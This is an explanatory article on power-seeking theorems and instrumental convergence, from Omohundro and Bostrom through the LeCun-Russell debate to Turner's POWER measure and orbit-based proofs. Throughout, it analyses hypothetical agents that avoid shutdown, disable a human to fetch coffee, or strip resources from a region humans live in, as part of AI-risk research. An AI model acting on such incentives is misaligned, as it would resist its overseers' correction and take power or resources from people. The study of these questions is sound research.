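# Power-seeking theorems and the case for AI risk without an intelligence explosion

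## The claim that AI systems would seek power, before there were theorems

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions are best across a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best known of them between 2019 and 2021. They showed that in many simple model environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The results drew attention because they seemed to support an older, informal claim that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would try to gain power, and that some of them might take it from humans.

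The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm and acquiring resources. In the accompanying talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by the standard of its own goal. More energy, matter and time would help it play chess, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting whoever holds those things now. Omohundro later reduced the shutdown argument to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

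The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He infers what agents will likely do from what would help them, two claims that Thorstad (2026) distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

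Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately odd: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi indefinitely, and making as many paperclips as possible. An agent with any of these unrelated goals does better if it still exists next year, if nobody has rewritten its goal, and if it has more hardware and energy. A second thesis of Bostrom's, the "orthogonality thesis", is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, being clever would not by itself lead a system to drop such a silly goal.

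### Motive and means

An AI system with a reason to seek power may still be unable to get it. In the older argument for AI risk, the ability came from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that begins when AI systems become good at improving AI systems. One system would pull so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could stop it. Instrumental convergence was the reason to expect that such a system would use its lead against people even if nobody had given it a hostile goal.

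In their review of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat extreme capability as one way an AI system could obtain power, and an intelligence explosion as one reason to expect extreme capability. They list two other routes to power. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could hold a great deal of power collectively if its members cooperated. Humans might also hand power over voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen can therefore still think the risk is serious, and Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report makes a case for serious risk that doesn't depend on an explosion.

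The case for AI risk without an intelligence explosion requires more of instrumental convergence than the older case did, because it concerns AI systems that may have rivals. Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, applies to what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. A singleton gives up almost nothing by acquiring more resources, so even a slight use for them is reason enough to do so. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. With no better use for its time, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count. He is much more cautious about agents that compete with others of similar power. For them, he wrote, strategic considerations may bring important qualifications that nobody yet fully understands.

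Without an intelligence explosion, that harder case is the normal one. If no single system can overpower everyone, the danger has to come from many systems, or from systems that people have put in positions of trust. It then matters how common the motive to seek power is and whether it outweighs the risk of getting caught. A slower path also gives developers time to notice this tendency and train against it, so the danger remains only if the tendency persists despite that training.

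Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push AI systems to pursue clear goals consistently, because each system would look for irrationalities in itself and remove them. Anyone who leaves rapid self-improvement out of the argument needs another reason to expect AI systems to behave this way.

### LeCun, Zador and Russell in 2019

In September 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence and dominance went together in primate evolution, but that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so an AI system would have that instinct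 only if someone built it in. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) later cited the article for the view that the worry comes from anthropomorphizing AI, although Zador and LeCun did not use the word "anthropomorphic".

This doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no instincts either. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the point when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy environment in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human switches the agent off with probability *p*, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the agent leaves the human alone, the coffee arrives with probability 1 − *p*; if it presses the button, the coffee arrives for certain. Pressing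 is therefore optimal for any *p* above zero, even though the agent has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell had already said in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that a machine told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and LeCun pasted the quotation into the thread.

LeCun pointed out that the coffee-fetching robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. His main objection was that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to correct the objective later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Zador thought killing humans would be the optimal strategy in hardly any realistic scenario, because a robot that is not omnipotent risks retaliation if it attacks people, and an omnipotent one has endless other ways to protect itself.

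Both objections can be added to Russell's calculation. Let *c* be the penalty in the objective for harming the human, measured in cups of coffee, and let *q* be the chance that pressing the button backfires and loses the coffee. Pressing now is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *q* + *c*. Russell had set *c* and *q* to zero. LeCun expected designers to make *c* large, and Zador expected *q* to be large in the real world.

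Russell replied to LeCun that people put the wrong objective into powerful systems all the time, and gave Facebook's own past practice of maximizing clickthroughs as an example. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

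Russell showed with one example that an agent can have reason to disable a human without any instinct for survival or dominance. But Zador had asked how common such behaviour would be, and a single example can't show how often it is optimal across the goals and environments that matter.

### A first formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already attempted something more general in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They divided a model universe into regions, each in some state at each moment. The agent acts in every region, and its available actions there depend on the resources it allocates. Its utility, the number it tries to maximize, is the sum over regions of how good each region's final state is.

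Now suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps one where humans live, meaning that it values every state of that region equally. Suppose the region also offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and gives back whatever it used, roughly as solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. Their main theorem is that if these new resources would let the agent do better across all the other regions than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region it is indifferent to.

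This holds because the agent could have carried out any strategy that takes nothing from the region even without the extra resources. Such a strategy therefore scores at most *u* elsewhere, and a better one is available. An agent that cares about the humans' region will still take resources from it if they bring a gain of more than Δ elsewhere, where Δ is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states.

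Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked through a toy example. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the humans' region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, provided enough 0s elsewhere still need flipping. If the region has a positive weight, the agent sets some of its bits to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. In both cases, the agent destroys whatever arrangement the humans preferred.

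The paper calls its theorems mathematically easy, acknowledges that no real system can maximize utility perfectly, and admits that its model handles self-preservation awkwardly because the agent stands outside the world it acts on.

The more serious limitation is that the main theorem applies only to goals for which extra resources make a strictly better outcome possible. Goals in the model are about the states of regions, not about resources, and depend on resources only through this condition. Turner (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, called it a big assumption that an agent's utility depends on "resources" at all, and asked what resources are in the first place. If an agent can satisfy its goal completely with what it already has, the condition fails and the main theorem gives no result. Only a weaker result remains, that taking a compatible cheap lunch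 does no harm to the goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also did not count how many goals meet the condition, which one would need to know to call the behaviour typical.

### States, actions and rewards

Turner dropped resources from the setup and began with a much simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP describes an environment by its states, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. One of Turner's examples has five states. The agent begins at *start* and can go to *candy* or *wait*. From *wait*, it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*. Every move in this example is certain to succeed.

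Once the agent reaches *candy*, *chocolate* or *hug*, it stays there forever. A state that no action can leave is a terminal state.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning each state a number for how good it is to be there. The numbers below are one of infinitely many possible reward functions.

| State | Possible next states | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | *candy*, *wait* | 0 |
| *candy* | *candy* | 0.6 |
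| *wait* | *chocolate*, *hug* | 0.1 |
| *chocolate* | *chocolate* | 0.9 |
| *hug* | *hug* | 0.3 |

The agent collects reward at every time step, including each step it spends in a terminal state. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later reward counts. Reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as reward now, reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. A path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and onward is therefore worth

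R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …

With γ at 0.5, going from *start* to *candy* is worth 0.6 in total, and going through *wait* to *chocolate* is worth 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.38. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the better path changes from *candy* to *chocolate* when γ rises above 0.625, because *chocolate* gives more reward per step but takes one step longer to reach.

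A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the agent may never visit. For a given reward function and discount rate, an optimal policy gets the agent the most discounted reward possible from every state. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy here goes from *start* to *candy*. It also chooses *chocolate* over *hug* at *wait*, although an agent that follows it from *start* never reaches *wait*. The total discounted reward an agent gets by following an optimal policy from a state is that state's optimal value, which Turner later uses to build his formal measure of power.

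The theorems represent shutdown or death as terminal states. If we rename *candy* as *off*, the same five states describe an agent that can accept shutdown at once or carry on and choose between two futures. *Off* has a reward like every other state, and that reward need not be low. If the reward for *off* is 1 and the other numbers in the table stay the same, going straight to *off* is optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

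## Power as the average ability to reach goals

A single reward function can't show how much power a state gives an agent. For an agent that gets its highest reward at *off*, no state is better than one step from shutdown. Turner proposed averaging how well an agent could do from a state across many different reward functions. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he starts from the everyday idea of power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Losing a limb reduces that ability and death ends it, while money and social standing increase it because they help with most things a person might want.

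Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, gave the idea a formula. He writes the formal quantity in capitals, as POWER, to keep it apart from the ordinary word. For a state *s* and a discount rate γ,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*, γ) is the optimal value of *s* for a reward function R, and E means the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

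The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent collects that reward for starting at *s*, whatever it does next. The remaining rewards, from the next step onward, are weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step on, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

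In a simpler version of the earlier example, *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are all one step from *start*, and the agent stays wherever it goes. Each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to whichever of the three has the highest reward, so the POWER of *start* is the expected value of the highest of three draws.

The chance that *n* such draws all fall below *x* is *x*ⁿ. The expected highest draw is the integral of 1 − *x*ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is *n*/(*n* + 1), so three choices give 3/4. An agent that is already at *candy* has no choice left, so its POWER is 1/2. With these rewards, no state can have POWER below 1/2. In an environment of *N* states, the highest possible POWER is *N*/(*N* + 1), for a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there.

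With *wait* back in place, the agent can reach *chocolate* and *hug* only through *wait*. The POWER of *start* is then the expected value of the larger of two numbers: the reward for *candy*, and (1 − γ) times the reward for *wait* plus γ times the larger of the rewards for *chocolate* and *hug*. This expected value equals 2/3 + γ²/12. When γ is near 0, the agent cares only about the next step, where it has two options, and POWER is close to 2/3. When γ is near 1, the reward for *wait* hardly matters, so the agent is in effect choosing among three final states, and POWER is close to 3/4.

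Turner calls an action POWER-seeking compared with another if the state it leads to has higher expected POWER. *Candy* has a POWER of 1/2, and *wait* has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate because two final states are one step away from it. Waiting is therefore POWER-seeking compared with taking the candy.

### How many reward functions favour waiting

POWER measures how good a state is on average. How often an action is optimal is a separate question with its own calculation. From *start*, waiting is optimal when the reward for *candy* is lower than the second of the two numbers above. Since the reward for *candy* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of that is simply the average of the second number:

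(1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

Half of all reward functions favour waiting when γ is near 0, and two thirds do when γ is near 1. The two thirds is easy to see directly. An agent that cares mostly about the distant future wants to end up in the best of the three final states, each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them lie beyond *wait*. (That the POWER of *wait* is also 2/3 is a coincidence.)

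The first version of the theorems, from 2019 and 2020, generalises this. It assumes that the reward for each state is drawn independently from the same distribution, so no state has a better chance of a high reward than any other. Suppose that every path worth taking ends in one of *n* terminal states. If the agent can reach *m* of them only by taking a certain action, then as γ approaches 1 that action is optimal for a fraction *m*/*n* of reward functions.

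Turner uses Tic-Tac-Toe as an illustration. He treats the opponent's fixed strategy as part of the environment, so each of the agent's moves gets an automatic reply. A finished game stays on its final board forever. Every board gets its own random reward, so winning has no special status. In one position, five of the agent's moves end the game, and a sixth continues it and leaves five other final boards reachable. For an agent that cares enough about the future, the sixth move is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each of the other five is optimal for 10%.

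The argument about shutdown has the same form. If *off* is one final state among a thousand, it has the highest reward under one reward function in a thousand, and a farsighted agent with any of the others does better by avoiding it. This depends on the model having a single shutdown state. The same reasoning suggests that most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man, where touching one leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities.

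An action can be more likely than any other to be optimal without being optimal for most reward functions. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, the sixth move is optimal only as often as the five game-ending moves combined. An appendix to a later version of Turner's paper gives an example in which the action most likely to be optimal is optimal for only two fifths of reward functions.

Turner assumed independent, identically distributed rewards, although he did not think real tasks have them. He needed an assumption of this kind because a tailored distribution can make any action look favoured. For example, if only *candy* ever carries a reward, every reward function favours *candy*. The 2021 theorems replaced the assumption with a comparison across orbits, meaning all the ways of swapping which states get which rewards.

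### More POWER, but optimal less often

The 2019 paper also claimed a general link between POWER and optimal behaviour. One of its theorems divides the POWER of a state among the paths that lead out of it. A set of paths contributes the reward it brings in, averaged over all reward functions, with zero counted for those under which the paths are not optimal. If one set contributes 100 times as much as another, and rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that the first set is at least 50 times as likely to contain the optimal path. Turner took this as proof that optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

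The waiting example shows the problem. With γ near 1, the paths through *wait* contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and the path to *candy* contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, where 2/3 and 1/3 are the shares of reward functions that favour each route. Calculating the contributions therefore requires already knowing how often each route is optimal, which is what the theorem was supposed to show.

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, two AI alignment researchers, pointed out the problem. Before the end of 2019, Turner published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, in which he called the relationship "a bit tautological" and said he would soften his claims. He knew of no error in the proofs, and the results that count final states did not depend on this theorem. He had hoped to show that optimal agents head for the states with the most power, but the correction includes a counterexample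 that Shah suggested.

In the example, a person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. They can still go to college after trade school. The waiting example has the same structure if we add an arrow from *candy* to *wait*, so that the agent can stay at *candy* or leave it. With this arrow, the numbers for γ near 1 are as follows.

| First move | POWER of the state it leads to | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal |
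|---|---|---|
| to *candy* | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| to *wait* | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Going to *candy* keeps all three final states available, so it seeks POWER compared with going to *wait*. Yet it is optimal only if *candy* has the best reward of the three, because an agent that would rather end up at *chocolate* or *hug* has no reason to stop at *candy* on the way. The appendix to the later version of the paper gives a counterexample with this structure and shows that it holds whatever distribution the independent rewards are drawn from.

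The result shows that the link between POWER and optimal action is not true by definition. POWER measures how good a position is for an agent that has not yet learned its goal, whereas an optimal agent already knows its goal when it acts and starts from a particular place. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Turner gave the example of someone with a device that can teleport them anywhere on Earth except one spot. They could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that spot too. The upgrade would add a little power, but for almost every destination it would waste time.

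A positive result therefore needs conditions on the environment. In the simplest case, the agent chooses between two branches that share no final states. If one branch leads to more final states and γ is close enough to 1, taking that branch both seeks POWER and is more likely to be optimal. The college example doesn't meet the condition of separate final states because its branches overlap.

### What POWER depends on

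POWER-seeking is a comparison between actions at one moment, so the same agent can seek POWER at one step and discard it at the next. Turner imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money and discarded it by burning the money, but there is no clear answer to whether the clown gained power overall.

The comparison also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose one state offers a choice of two final states immediately, and another offers a choice of three after one step of delay. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has (1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 3/4, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3. Turner gives the everyday example of two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first roommate gains short-term POWER,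 and the second gains long-term POWER.

In the limit where γ reaches 1, the agent cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. It can already reach anything it could reach after a preparatory step, and the delay does not matter. If it can stay where it is, staying preserves as much POWER as any other action. An optimal agent will still usually move on, much as people earn money in order to spend it. So for very farsighted agents, the formal claim is about keeping options open. In the model, acquiring power in the everyday sense, such as by earning money, amounts to staying on the route to states the agent could already reach.

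POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose high rewards are rarer, so that the chance of a draw below *x* is √*x* instead of *x*. The expected highest of *n* draws falls to *n*/(*n* + 2), and in the comparison between two options now and three options later, the delayed choice has more POWER once γ is above 5/8. Turner had noticed this pattern in small examples, where the agent starts to seek power at lower discount rates when reward is harder to come by. If states have different reward distributions, their ranking can change completely. For example, when only *candy* ever carries a reward, *candy* has more POWER than *wait* even though the agent can do nothing there.

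### Resources, reachable states and empowerment

The definition of POWER does not mention resources. Money raises POWER on Earth because it lets an agent reach states it could not reach otherwise, but the same banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Leaving resources out of the definition avoids the assumption about them that Turner criticised in Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In a review below Turner's post, John Wentworth objected that a Markov decision process treats the whole world as one undivided state, which makes it hard to say which parts of the world an agent controls, or that two agents are competing for the same thing. Turner agreed. POWER therefore measures one agent's prospects rather than its power over people.

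An older measure, empowerment, does not use rewards. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) traces it to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity between actions and states. This is the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry into the state that follows. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In the original waiting example, *start* has an empowerment of 1 bit at one step, since the agent can reach two states, and about 1.58 bits at two steps, since it can reach three.

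Turner had two main complaints about this measure. It requires choosing a number of steps, and in one of his small environments the result can change sharply depending on whether that number is odd or even. Counting reachable states also ignores whether the agent can remain in them. An agent that can stay in the better of two states is better off than one that can visit it only briefly, but both can reach the same states. POWER reflects this difference because it adds up reward over time.

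Empowerment can also be a motive. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes agents with a built-in drive to keep options open, which prefer a region where they have more control even if it brings no more immediate reward. The agents in Turner's theorems only maximise reward, and POWER is a measure that an observer applies to the states they pass through.

Calculating POWER requires choosing a distribution over rewards. Oberman (2026) rejects POWER for this reason in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which studies how much control a person might lose to an AI adviser. That person has one set of goals, so Oberman sees no need to average over others. He also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. Thorstad paraphrases POWER as the ability to reach valuable states, but a state can be valuable without the agent having any control. If *candy* always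 has a reward of 1, its POWER is 1 even though the agent is stuck there. This problem disappears when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, because an agent with no choices then always has the lowest possible POWER.

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defines power without an average. In his simplest version, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus at least one more. This definition is harder to dispute, but it leaves many situations unranked. It can't compare *wait* with *candy* in the original example, because each leads to something the other doesn't. POWER ranks *wait* higher because the reward functions for which *candy* is best are outweighed in the average. Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as two of many ways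 to settle such cases. They all give the same ranking when one state is at least as good as another for every possible goal, but their rankings can differ in other cases.

### POWER for agents that are not optimal

Because V\* assumes optimal behaviour, the definition can overstate what an agent is able to do. Some policy has the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say the reader has the power to win the lottery. The appendix to the later version of Turner's paper therefore defines a variant that replaces V\* with the value achieved by the policy an agent would actually follow. A rule, written pol, gives this policy for each reward function and discount rate. If the rule always gives an optimal policy, the variant is the same as ordinary POWER.

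Turner gives the example of an environment with an enormous number of actions. Half of them take the agent from the starting state to a state on the left, and half to a state on the right. From the left state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find three of the final states, but it will almost certainly never find the two that can each be reached by only one action.

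With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the variant gives these values:

| What the agent can do | Starting state | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Acts optimally | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The optimal agent has more power on the right, where it can choose among three final states. The agent that doesn't know the rare actions has more power on the left, because it can reach only one final state from the right. It could also gain power without moving by discovering the two rare actions, which would raise its score at the starting state from 3/4 to 5/6.

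## Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

In the 2021 NeurIPS version of their paper, Turner and colleagues drop the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed, and compare each reward function with the rest of its orbit. If the environment has a certain kind of symmetry, at least as many reward functions favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Thorstad calls this framework the Orbital Markov Model, and most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

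### Permutations and orbits

A permutation of the states changes which states get which rewards. The simplest kind swaps the rewards of two states, such as *candy* and *chocolate*. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can turn it into, including the original.

Suppose the three final states in the waiting example have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign these rewards.

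| *candy* | *chocolate* | *hug* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | to *candy* |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | to *candy* |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | to *wait* |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | to *wait* |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | to *wait* |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | to *wait* |

Two of the six favour *candy* and four favour waiting. The full orbit also includes permutations that move rewards to and from *start* and *wait*. If both of those states begin with a reward of 0, the orbit has 60 members, because five rewards have 120 orderings and swapping the two zeros makes no difference. Waiting is best for 40 of the 60, which is still two thirds.

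With any three different rewards, such as 100, 2 and 1, the same four rows favour waiting.

The same argument applies to shutdown. Let *off* be one of *n* final states that the agent can reach, each with a different reward. The rewards can be ordered in *n*! ways, and *off* has the highest reward in (*n* − 1)! of them, so shutdown is best in 1/*n* of the orderings. If several final states tie for the highest reward, *off* is more often among the best, but it is never the only best one. When *off* is among them, the agent does equally well by reaching another of the tied states.

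### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues give "most" a technical meaning. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be two numbers that depend on the reward function, such as the most an agent can get by waiting and the most it can get by taking the candy. The relation *f*₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ *f*₂ holds if every orbit satisfies

N(*f*₁ > *f*₂) ≥ N(*f*₁ < *f*₂)

where N is the number of members of the orbit for which the inequality is true. Members for which the two numbers are equal count for neither side.

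This technical sense of "most" is stricter than the everyday one because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, however unusual the starting reward function, but it is also looser because an even split is enough. Suppose a robot can only leave a vase intact for good or break it. Swapping the rewards for these two outcomes reverses the robot's preference, so the orbit splits evenly, and "most" reward functions favour leaving the vase intact while "most" also favour breaking it. The theorems therefore include an extra condition under which the relation holds in only one direction, which means that at least some orbits have a strict majority favouring the larger set of options.

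Most members of an orbit may rank one state above a second, and most may rank the second above a third, without most ranking the first above the third. This can happen because the two majorities need not consist of the same members.

The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose someone believes that exactly one final state carries a reward, and gives *candy* a 70% chance of being that state, *chocolate* 20% and *hug* 10%. Taking the candy is then more likely to be optimal than waiting. Permuting the states reassigns the percentages. *Candy* gets the 70% in only two of the six arrangements, and waiting is more likely to be optimal in the other four. The independent, identically distributed rewards of the earlier theorems are an extreme case. Permuting the states leaves their distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality must hold for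 that member.

The relation counts each permutation once, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. A majority of an orbit therefore doesn't by itself give a probability. Tarsney gets probabilities in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by assuming that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any of its permutations.

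### How the proof works

A large environment has too many permutations to count, so the proof pairs reward functions instead. Suppose a reward function strictly favours *candy*, and swap the rewards of *candy* and *chocolate*. *Chocolate* now has the reward that made *candy* the best choice, and *candy* has a lower one, so the new reward function favours waiting. The swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating it restores the original. So at least as many members of the orbit favour waiting as favour *candy*.

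The pairing doesn't work in reverse. If the rewards for *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are 1, 2 and 3, the swap changes them to 2, 1 and 3, and *hug* is still the best. This is why waiting can be best in more than half of the table's rows. The first swap turns the two rows where *candy* is best into two of the four where waiting is best, and a second swap, between *candy* and *hug*, turns them into the other two. Turner later generalised this, showing that if the larger set of options contains *k* separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of every orbit.

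To extend the argument to other environments, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by what they call its visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. An agent that goes from *start* to *candy* spends 1 unit of time at *start* and γ/(1 − γ) units at *candy*. An agent that goes through *wait* to *chocolate* spends 1 unit at *start*, γ units at *wait* and γ²/(1 − γ) units at *chocolate*. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time spent there. When transitions are random, the visit distribution lists expected times.

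Let A and B be two sets of visit distributions. B contains a copy of A if some relabelling φ of the states turns every member of A into a member of B. The relabelling must undo itself when applied twice, so it can only swap states in pairs or leave them where they are. Write V(A, *R*) for the highest value available in A under the reward function *R*, and φ*R* for the relabelled reward function. If *R* strictly favours the smaller set A, then

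V(B, φ*R*) ≥ V(A, *R*) > V(B, *R*) ≥ V(A, φ*R*)

The first inequality holds because B contains the relabelled version of the best option in A, and an option keeps its value when the relabelling changes the rewards to match. The second is the assumption that *R* favours A. The third is the first inequality with φ*R* in place of *R*, since relabelling φ*R* gives back *R*. Together, they imply that φ*R* strictly favours B. Every reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so those that favour A can't be a majority in any orbit.

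An agent may also have options in neither set. φ must then leave this remaining group unchanged, because otherwise the swap might make one of them the best option. Several of the theorems' conditions are there to guarantee this.

### Results for every discount rate

Two of the paper's propositions hold for every γ from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. Write ℱ(*s*) for the set of visit distributions available from a state *s*, and ℱnd(*s*) for the non-dominated ones, meaning those that are strictly best for at least one reward function and discount rate. Alternating between two states is dominated if the agent could stay in either, because staying in the better one is at least as good. According to the proposition, if ℱ(*s*) contains a copy of ℱnd(*s*′), then

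POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ)

If *s* offers a copy, up to a relabelling, of every option worth having (every non-dominated option) at *s*′, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s*′ for most reward distributions. The rewards must be bounded so that the averages exist. If *s* also offers a non-dominated option outside that copy, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 the reverse is false, so *s*′ does not have at least as much POWER as *s* for most reward distributions.

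Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, *a* and *a*′, at a state *s*. It requires that the visit distributions available to an agent that takes *a* contain a copy of those available to an agent that takes *a*′. Its two conclusions each need a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to *s* after taking *a*′, then *a* leads to at least as much expected POWER as *a*′ for most bounded reward distributions.
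- Suppose the agent can get from *s* to the states that lie beyond *a* and *a*′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, at *s*. Then P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*s*, *a*′, γ), where P(*s*, *a*, γ) is the probability that *a* is optimal at *s*.

Here too, if a non-dominated option outside the copy is available after *a*, both relations hold in only one direction when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

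These conclusions are strong, but they require the copy to match the original at every discount rate. Even the waiting example doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches *candy* after one step and *chocolate* after two, so no relabelling turns one path into the other.

When the condition fails, the conclusion can fail too. If γ is 0.5, waiting beats *candy* only when the reward for *candy* is lower than the average of the reward for *wait* and the higher of the rewards for *chocolate* and *hug*. The rewards 27, 26, 24, 18 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. *Candy* is best in 70 of them and waiting in 50. The 0 explains much of this difference. If it falls on *wait*, waiting is never best. If it falls on *chocolate*, the agent can still choose *hug*, but that gives waiting no special advantage.

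A small change to the environment restores the result. Adding a state called *pause* between *start* and *candy* puts every final state two steps away. Swapping *pause* with *wait*, and *candy* with *chocolate*, turns the path to *candy* into the path to *chocolate*, and waiting also leaves open the path to *hug*. Waiting is therefore optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, and it is POWER-seeking for most reward distributions. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries these two propositions require are hard to satisfy.

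### Results for average reward

Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 require less symmetry because they don't depend on how the agent reaches the states where it ends up. They concern an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which the paper treats as the case γ = 1. Rewards collected only a few times along the way don't affect this average, so what matters is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. An agent that settles at *candy* spends all its time there, while one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. The paper calls these shares a recurrent state distribution, and RSD(*s*) is the set of such distributions available from *s*.

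Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions, D and D′, both available from *s*. It requires that D contain a copy of D′. It also requires that the agent's other non-dominated long-run options involve none of the states that appear in D or D′. Then

P(D, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that a distribution in D gives the highest average reward. If D also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the relation holds in one direction only. The original waiting example now qualifies without the *pause* state. D′ consists of settling at *candy*, and D consists of settling at *chocolate* or at *hug*.

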